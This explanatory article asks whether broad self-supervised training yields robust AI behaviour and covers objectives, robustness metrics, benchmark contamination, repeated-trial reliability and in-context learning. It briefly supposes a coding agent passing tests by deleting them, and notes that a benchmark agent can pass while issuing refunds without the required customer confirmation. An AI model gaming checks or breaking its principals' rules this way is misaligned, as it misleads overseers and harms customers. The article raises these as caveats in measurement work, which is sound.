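# Does broad self-supervised training yield robust behaviour without a specified objective?

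## What does it mean to train a model without a specified objective?

In self-supervised training, a machine-learning model learns to predict targets taken from the data itself. The training program hides part of a text, image or recording, has the model predict the hidden part, and then adjusts the model to make similar predictions slightly better. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can use far more of it than people could annotate by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way, as are many models that interpret images or steer robots.

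The phrase "without a specified objective" is confusing, because self-supervised training has an exact objective. It means here that developers do not tell the model which tasks it will later do. The resulting models can nevertheless translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. Experiments can show whether this behaviour holds up in situations the training data did not cover, and whether it holds up better than behaviour that engineers shaped towards a stated goal.

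### The objective that is there

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimises the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens scored, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote the sum with the opposite sign, as a quantity to maximise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same form for current models.

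In an example with invented probabilities, a model is trained on the sentence "The kettle is boiling". After "The", it gives "kettle" a probability of 0.01, since thousands of other words could follow. After "The kettle", it gives "is" 0.30, and after "The kettle is", it gives "boiling" 0.50. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the penalties are 4.61, 1.20 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 2.17. If further training raises the probability of "boiling" to 0.80, the last penalty falls to 0.22 and the loss to 2.01. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats this process over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

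A model can lower its loss by using anything in the earlier text that helps prediction, such as grammar, facts about everyday objects or the habits of a particular writer. Truth and usefulness matter only to the extent that they make the next token easier to predict. The loss also weights all tokens equally, so an error on a digit in a drug dose adds no more to it than an equally large error on an adjective. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) criticised this in their own model, GPT-3, writing in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the objective "lacks a notion of what is most important to predict".

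Masked prediction, another self-supervised objective, hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. The gap can fall anywhere, so the model can use the context on both sides. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts", and the same method works with patches of an image. Image-text matching, the method behind OpenAI's image model CLIP, trains the model to give an image and its own caption similar numerical codes, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. People wrote those captions for their own reasons, not as labels for a task.

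### Stating the task: rewards and costs

In reinforcement learning a designer does state what the system should achieve, as a numerical reward. The system acts, collects reward, and training adjusts it to collect more. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a heating system receives a reward of 1 for every hour in which a house is comfortable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three comfortable hours in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because the sum includes later rewards, an action that brings no immediate reward, such as warming the house before anyone wakes, can still increase the total. Next-token pretraining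 has no counterpart to this, because the text is already fixed and a prediction doesn't change what comes after it.

A control engineer would more likely write a cost for the same house and derive the heating rule from equations for how the house gains and loses heat:

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{N}\left[q\,(y_t-y^*)^2 + \rho\, u_t^2\right]$$

The cost grows with the gap between the temperature $y_t$ and the target $y^*$, and with the heater's power $u_t$; the engineer picks their weights, $q$ and $\rho$. With $q = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, an hour spent two degrees too cold with the heater at power 1 has a cost of 4.5. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, is a widely used way to minimise such a sum. Mathematically, a cost is a reward with its sign flipped. The practical difference is that the engineer also supplies a model of the system, which gives some idea of when the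 controller is likely to fail. Neither a cost nor a reward accounts for anything the designer left out of the formula, such as noise at night.

Imitation learning falls between these methods and plain prediction. A robot learner is trained on recordings of people doing something and learns to reproduce their actions. One common loss is $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, averaged over the recorded steps, which is the next-token loss with actions in place of tokens. This loss includes no reward, but the demonstrator's goals still shape the recorded actions. Someone clearing a table wants to empty it without breaking any glasses, and both aims affect how they move, even though nobody wrote them down. Their habits affect how they move too. If they always start on the left, we can't tell from the recordings alone whether that was part of the job.

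Much of the text on the internet demonstrates how to do some task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, attributed the model's range to the "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks" in the web pages it was trained on. A translated sentence printed beside its original demonstrates translation, whatever the writer's purpose. One could fairly describe language pretraining as imitation learning from a huge, unsorted group of people with conflicting aims. "No objective" is then an even worse description, because the data contain many purposes that nobody has chosen among.

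The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm minimises or maximises. The task specification describes what the system should achieve, as a reward, a cost, labels or an instruction. A system's goal, if it has one, is what its behaviour actually works towards, which researchers have to find out by observation. Even a carefully designed reward does not guarantee that a system will pursue the intended goal, since it can come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. A system trained without a task specification may still have a goal.

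### Broad data, and what counts as new

GPT-3's training data illustrates what "broad" means. Brown and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 22% from pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Two collections of books supplied 8% each, and English Wikipedia supplied 3%. Some sources were sampled more heavily than others relative to their size. The filtered web text contained 410 billion tokens and Wikipedia only 3 billion, so Wikipedia's share of the training data was several times its share of the available text.

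Later models train on much more data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an openly released language model, reports using 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining alone. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists the training data as public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

Developers who train a model on broad data without specifying a task still make many choices that shape what it can learn. The GPT-3 team cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled reference collections they considered good. They trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web text. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from users. Developers also make choices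 about the objective. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some image methods randomly alter the colours of training pictures, which teaches the model to disregard colour.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. This distinction is fairly easy to draw for a specialised model but harder after broad pretraining, as an example from Bommasani and colleagues shows. Researchers pretrain a model on unlabelled satellite images from around the world, train it further on labelled images from Nigeria to estimate poverty, and then test it in Malawi. Malawi is out-of-distribution for the Nigerian labels, but the pretraining data may well have included Malawian landscapes. Success in Malawi would therefore show that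 the model can apply what it learned from one country's labels to another country, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model performs on terrain absent from all its training data.

The difficulty is worse for text, because no one has read the training set. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's data, but a bug left some overlaps in, and retraining would have been too expensive. Anyone who claims that a model handled something "new" therefore needs to state what was new, and relative to which stage of training.

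### How the task arrives

A pretrained language model gets its task when someone writes a prompt. Put "TL;DR" after an article and a likely continuation is a summary. Brown and colleagues described this as using the input text "as a form of task specification": an instruction, a few worked examples, or both, with no change to the parameters. They called a test zero-shot if the prompt held an instruction and no examples. (Why training on prediction should make this possible at all is a separate matter.)

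*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* shows how much the specification can matter. In the LAMBADA test, the model must supply the last word of a passage, but a model that merely continues text has no way to tell that the passage should end there, so it spreads probability over other valid continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in the prompt, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several. The model was the same each time, so part of its apparent lack of ability came from a prompt that didn't specify the task.

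Developers of today's products train the pretrained model further rather than relying on prompts alone. Instella-MoE, for example, first went through mid-training on about 100 billion tokens, focused on science and reasoning, and then a stage that extended the length of text it could handle. Next came supervised fine-tuning on example requests paired with good responses, then preference tuning on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

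Supervised fine-tuning still uses the next-token loss, but usually counts only the tokens of the response, not those of the instruction, as *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes. *TrajLong* (2026) does the same for software agents. Its mid-training scores every position, while its fine-tuning scores only the assistant's reasoning, responses and tool calls. The main change is in the data, because someone has chosen the examples to show the behaviour they want. This is imitation learning in text, and an explicit reward is introduced only with reinforcement learning.

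Mid-training is hard to classify because its objective is self-supervised, but developers choose the data with particular tasks in mind. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models now receive hundreds of billions of tokens of long texts and records of agents at work, which ordinary pretraining data almost entirely lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the purpose of mid-training as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. The term "base model" can hide this stage. Strictly, it means a model that has only been pretrained, but the checkpoint that Instella-MoE's developers released as "Base" had already been through mid-training.

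Few deployed models are purely self-supervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and in the model's system card OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment to factors ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can seldom separate the effects of these stages. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built its newest models. A commercial chatbot's robustness is therefore weak evidence about self-supervised training alone. Better evidence comes from models whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage, or from experiments that vary one stage and hold the others fixed.

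### History: from GPT-1 to "foundation models"

Self-supervised learning is decades old, but it has been the basis for nearly all language processing only since about 2018. That year, OpenAI trained its first GPT model to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned it separately on labelled examples for each of 12 tasks, and it set new records on 9 of them. Pretraining gave the model a better starting point, but labels still specified the task.

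In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million unlabelled web pages. It then tested the model on reading comprehension, translation and summarisation without training it for any of them. The results were rudimentary and well short of those from specialised systems. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Given a few examples in the prompt, it beat models fine-tuned for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Current models far exceed all these scores.

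Brown and colleagues expected pure self-supervised scaling to run into limits, partly because a useful assistant takes actions towards goals as well as making predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and developers have since done both.

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" and "task-agnostic model" but chose "foundation" because it conveys that the model is unfinished. They described such models as "intermediary assets with no specified purpose before they are adapted".

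### Competence, reliability and intended ends

"Robust behaviour" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. A coding agent asked to repair a program in a language rare in its training data is competent if it can produce a working repair at all. Its reliability is how often it does so across repeated attempts and small differences in how people phrase the request. Neither skill nor consistency shows that the agent pursues the intended end, because it could make the failing tests pass by deleting them, and could do so skilfully every time, even in a language it had barely seen.

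The early GPT models were competent but unreliable. OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable. Bommasani and colleagues noted that GPT-3's accuracy at judging a film review depended on whether the prompt continued with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was", which a person would treat as the same question.

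Intended ends are harder to test because someone must first have intended something. We can check the behaviour of a reward-trained system or a designed controller against a formula, though the formula may not capture what its designer wanted. A base model has no comparable standard for its behaviour. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with nine more questions, as in an exam paper. Either can be an excellent prediction, and only the person who typed the question can judge one of them a failure.

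## How is robustness measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most robustness tests use a task with an agreed answer, such as naming the object in a photograph or putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers score the model under ordinary conditions, change something, and score it again. They can compare the two scores in several ways, and which model ranks as more robust sometimes depends on the method they choose.

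### Lost points and retained share

The raw drop is the number of percentage points a model loses. The retention ratio is the share of its ordinary ("clean") success that it keeps under disturbance:

$$\text{drop} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated both the drop in success rate and the ratio of disturbed to original success for seven robot-control models in simulation. Under disturbances such as blurred camera images and delayed commands, UniVLA fell from 79.0% success to 39.7%, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39.3 against 43.9) but kept a smaller share of its original success rate (50.2% against 52.6%). Both rankings are valid. The drop is the number of extra failures an operator can expect per hundred attempts,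 while the ratio allows for OpenVLA-OFT's higher starting success rate.

Both measures can make weak models look robust. A model that succeeds 10% of the time under all conditions has a drop of zero and perfect retention. On questions with two possible answers, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% is doing no better than guessing, yet its retention is 56%. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) dealt with this by calling an image classifier robust only if it started with at least 75% accuracy and kept 90% of it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same ratio to language agents but cap it at 1, so an agent gets no credit for happening to do better on reworded requests.

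An overall ratio also depends on which disturbances the testers include. LIBERO-MOR weights its 22 disturbances equally, but ten affect the camera image and only two affect the surroundings. Two of the seven models had overall retention above 50% even though they almost never succeeded when the instruction contained distracting text.

### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so a training method that raises both accuracies may have done nothing for robustness in particular. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate gains in robustness from gains in general accuracy. They compared 78 standard models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of them had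 earlier helped to assemble by repeating the original procedure. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points lay almost exactly on a line. Every model scored lower on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets.

To get a straight line they first transformed the accuracies. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, whereas going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so equal steps in accuracy are not equally hard. The logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% to allow for this. A linear regression on the standard models gives a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$, and from these the accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect under shift from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness $\rho$ is its height above that expectation:

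$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.693$, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A scores 80% on the standard test. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, adding the intercept gives 0.693, and converting back gives an expected score of 66.7% on the shifted test. Model A scores 70% on that test, so its effective robustness is 3.3 points.

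| Invented model | Standard | Shifted | Drop | Retention | Expected from line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 87.5% | 66.7% | +3.3 points |
| B | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 90.0% | 81.8% | −0.8 points |

Model B loses fewer points and keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but it does slightly worse than an ordinary model with the same accuracy would. B is still the better choice for most buyers because it is right more often on both tests. Effective robustness helps explain where a score came from, but it is a poor guide to choosing a model.

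Effective robustness can rise while a model's accuracy on shifted data falls. Some developers train classifiers on images that an algorithm has altered to fool them. Taori and colleagues found that such models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network design, scored an average of 8.5 points lower on that test than the same network without this training. The researchers therefore also required a gain in accuracy on the shifted data, which they called relative robustness.

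Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* to see how widely the line holds. They plotted accuracies using the probit transform, which converts each one into a position on the normal bell curve and works much like the logit. For ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. In their detailed tests on a smaller image collection, training longer, changing the settings and adding data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

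They also proved that a line should appear in a simple case. Two classes of data form round clouds, and the shift multiplies the separation between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and nudges them in a random direction. For any linear classifier, with many dimensions,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

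where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. The proof assumes that training gave the classifier no information about the direction of the nudge. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data can break this assumption and lift a model above the line. So a positive score may mean that the model learned something general, or only that its pretraining data included material like the shifted test.

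Under some shifts, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the new data. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relation negative, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy under shift.

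### Whose ordinary test?

Measuring effective robustness requires a reference test that represents ordinary conditions for every model being compared. ImageNet does this for models trained on ImageNet, but models like CLIP learn from captioned web images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) therefore avoided calling ImageNet "in-distribution" in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test can reverse which models appear more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, and tested them all on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the reference test was drawn from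 YFCC. A model tends to score poorly on the other group's reference test, which lowers its predicted score on ImageNetV2 and makes its actual score look better by comparison.

Their remedy was to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once, fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

Here $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on a test set from the other training source. Since captioned images have no class labels, the researchers labelled the images automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on each source and on mixtures of the two.

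Most of the apparent advantage then disappeared. Averaged over four shifted tests, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, while the plane, which uses both reference accuracies, explained 98%. Shi and colleagues also tested published LAION-trained models that they had not used in the fit. These models' average advantage fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

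The models still do well on paintings, but this result suggests that their accuracy there is about what their accuracy on both kinds of ordinary image would predict, which leaves little extra robustness to credit to the training method. A defender of broad training could fairly reply that broad data are supposed to improve accuracy on varied web images, and that Shi and colleagues have subtracted this benefit. Both can be right, because Shi and colleagues are asking what causes the models' success on paintings, while the defender is asking whether to expect it. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose.

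### Natural, synthetic and worst-case changes

A natural shift involves unaltered images, such as photographs of household objects from odd angles. A synthetic corruption adds noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images. In a worst-case, or adversarial, test, an algorithm searches for the small change most likely to cause the model being tested to fail. The rough equivalents in text are requests that customers phrase in their own way, typos inserted by a program, and a prompt that an attacker has refined until it works.

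Corruptions are popular because anyone can generate them, but they are a poor substitute for natural shifts. Among models trained with extra data or special robustness methods, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* found a similar split within a single model, a large version of CLIP, which kept 93.8% of its accuracy on natural shifts and 67.6% on artificial ones. Corruptions also can't be treated as a single category, since *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found no consistent ranking of network designs across types of perturbation.

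The weak relation makes sense because the tests change different things. Blur leaves a chair upright in its usual room, so a model can learn to cope with blur without learning what a chair looks like from below. Worst-case tests check whether any failure exists within a set limit, however rare, so a model could handle 999 out of 1,000 random disturbances and still fail. The general pattern has exceptions, such as the gains of attack-trained models on neighbouring video frames.

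A test made of natural images can still be artificial if the images are selected in an unusual way. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of that rapid improvement came from models no longer making the same mistakes as the ResNet-50.

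### Test material in the training data

Broad pretraining data may already contain the questions used to test a model. GPT-3's developers had trouble removing word-for-word overlaps, and reworded ones are harder to remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers found.

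They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unused half. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, four items in 10,000, accuracy on the unused half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Withholding half of a test is therefore a weak safeguard. Scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to MuSR, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test anyway. The search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows that duplicates can raise scores, but not that they raised Olmo 3's original score.

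With images, researchers can look for near-matches between the test and training sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) proposes removing the matching test images and scoring the model again. Others have removed the matches from the training data instead, and according to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), near-copies did not explain CLIP's performance. That rules out simple memorisation of the test, but deleting the near-copies of one sketch leaves every other sketch in the training data. For a model trained on much of the web, a sketch of a lemon may therefore be a new image of a familiar kind. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) observes that researchers rarely check whether the usual "out-of-distribution" tests are in fact out of distribution.

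### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score does not show whether a model can be relied on to repeat a success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a stricter measure for customer-service agents, the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then:

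$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{all-}k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding on eight attempts in a row. One that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, suits programming tasks where automatic tests can pick out the working attempt. It is misleading for an agent that handles refunds, because each customer gets one attempt and nobody discards the failed ones.

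In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. The tasks must have varied widely in difficulty, with the agent solving some almost always and others rarely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task its own success probability. The gap persists in newer models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 analytical tasks right at least once in three attempts, and 31% right all three times.

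To estimate these figures from $n$ recorded attempts with $c$ successes, researchers count the possible sets of $k$ attempts:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{all-}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. A random set of eight of those attempts excludes the failure 20% of the time, so the estimated chance that eight attempts all succeed is 20%. A tenth success would have made it 100%. Because single-task estimates are this unstable, they are useful only when averaged over many tasks or based on more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times. The attempts must also start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas assume earlier attempts do not affect later ones. An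 order that stayed cancelled after the agent's first attempt would violate that assumption.

An agent can pass a τ-bench task on all eight attempts and still break the rules each time. The checker compares the final database with the correct one and checks for required information in the agent's replies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it issues a return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's rules require.

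### How many trials are enough?

Software agents can repeat a task thousands of times, but somebody usually has to reset a robot's table after every attempt. According to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, comparisons of robot policies typically rest on 10 to 60 trials. A confidence interval shows how little that settles. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its success rates, is

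$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ the number of trials, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

If one hypothetical policy succeeds in 18 of 30 trials (60%) and another in 21 of 30 (70%), their confidence intervals run from 42% to 75% and from 52% to 83%. The usual approximation puts the difference between them anywhere from 14 points in favour of the first policy to 34 points in favour of the second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, assuming the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bigger gaps need fewer trials, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that even an 18-point lead over 20 trials leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading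 policy is actually the worse one.

Running more trials and retesting after a promising but inconclusive result raises the risk of a false positive under an ordinary statistical test, because each test is another chance to get one. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test that allows repeated looks at the data and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. Graded scores also help, because they distinguish a robot that drops the cup at the last moment from one that never moved. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to such scores, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a gap that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 graded ones.

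*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports 50 real-world trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. Under shifted conditions, only two of five familiar tasks showed a clear advantage for the pretrained and fine-tuned policy over one trained from scratch, although pooling the tasks made the advantage clear. The paper's uncertainty intervals describe one trained copy of each policy and leave out the variation that would come from training it again, so they support claims about those copies more firmly than claims about the training method.

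More repetitions cannot make up for testing too few situations. Repeating a fixed benchmark can measure average performance on that benchmark to any desired precision, but it provides much less information about tasks outside it. If a team claims that its robot can handle unfamiliar mugs and tries five mugs 40 times each, it has 200 trials but a sample of only five mugs.

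## Why would predicting broad data produce skills nobody asked for?

The web pages in a language model's training data demonstrate many tasks, usually without labels. A model trained to predict the next word on all of them will do better if it can tell from the earlier words what kind of page it is predicting. If a prompt resembles the start of a translation page, the model's best prediction will be a translation.

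Probability theory makes the argument more exact. If $z$ stands for the task that produced a text, the best prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the text so far:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_z P(z\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid z,x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Suppose a list begins "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:". Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 1% of lists in this format are English–French vocabulary lists, and that each of the two pairs is 1,000 times more probable on such a list than on any other. The odds in favour of an English–French list start at 1 to 99, rise to about 10 to 1 after the first pair, and reach about 10,000 to 1 after the second, so the model should predict "pain", the French word for bread.

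In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. The weighted average explains how a model can do this for tasks in its training data, but not for tasks missing from the data, because the average has no terms for them.

### Memorised tasks or a general method

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can solve tasks that weren't in their training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on problems simple enough to have a known best answer. Each task was a linear rule that turned eight input numbers into one output, with random noise added. The model read 16 input–output pairs from the same rule and predicted each output from the pairs before it. The researchers varied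 the number of distinct rules in the training data, up to about a million, and tested the models on new rules.

They compared the models with two formulas, each of which is the best possible predictor under its own assumption. The discrete estimator assumes that the rule is one of the $M$ training rules $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt:

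$$\hat w_{\text{discrete}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors that rule $i$ makes on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. Ridge regression assumes instead that the rule could be anything, with moderate values more likely than extreme ones. It fits a new rule to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero:

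$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The matrix $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With a single input, a rule is a slope, and ridge regression reduces to $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + 0.25)$. Suppose the training data contained only the slopes −1 and 1, and the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which come from a new slope of 2. The squared errors total 5 for slope 1 and 45 for slope −1, so the discrete estimator puts nearly all its weight on slope 1. Ridge regression gives a slope of 10 / 5.25 = 1.90.

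| Examples in the prompt | True slope | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2, new | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) | 2, new | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| (1, 1.5), a noisy example | 1, from training | 1.00 | 1.20 |

With more examples, ridge regression gets closer to the new slope, but the discrete estimator's estimate always stays within the range of slopes it started with. On a training task the discrete estimator does better, because ridge regression partly fits the noise and the discrete estimator does not. A model trained on a limited set of tasks can therefore do better in training by memorising them.

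With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the discrete estimator and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, their errors gradually approached those of ridge regression. To find where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of rules fixed and trained on more sequences from each. This extra training made the models more like the discrete estimator just below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (16,384 and 32,768), and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold was the same whether they trained for longer or used larger batches.

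Coverage alone can't explain this. At the threshold, the discrete estimator was still much worse than ridge regression on new rules, so 32,768 rules were too few to represent all possible ones. The transformers still matched ridge regression, which meant their training loss was higher than the discrete estimator's would have been. They could handle new rules only because training had not fully minimised that loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. Consistent with this, weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse.

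*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model that the paper's equations describe exactly. Further training worsened performance on new tasks when the model was trained on 10 tasks, but steadily improved it when the model was trained on 100.

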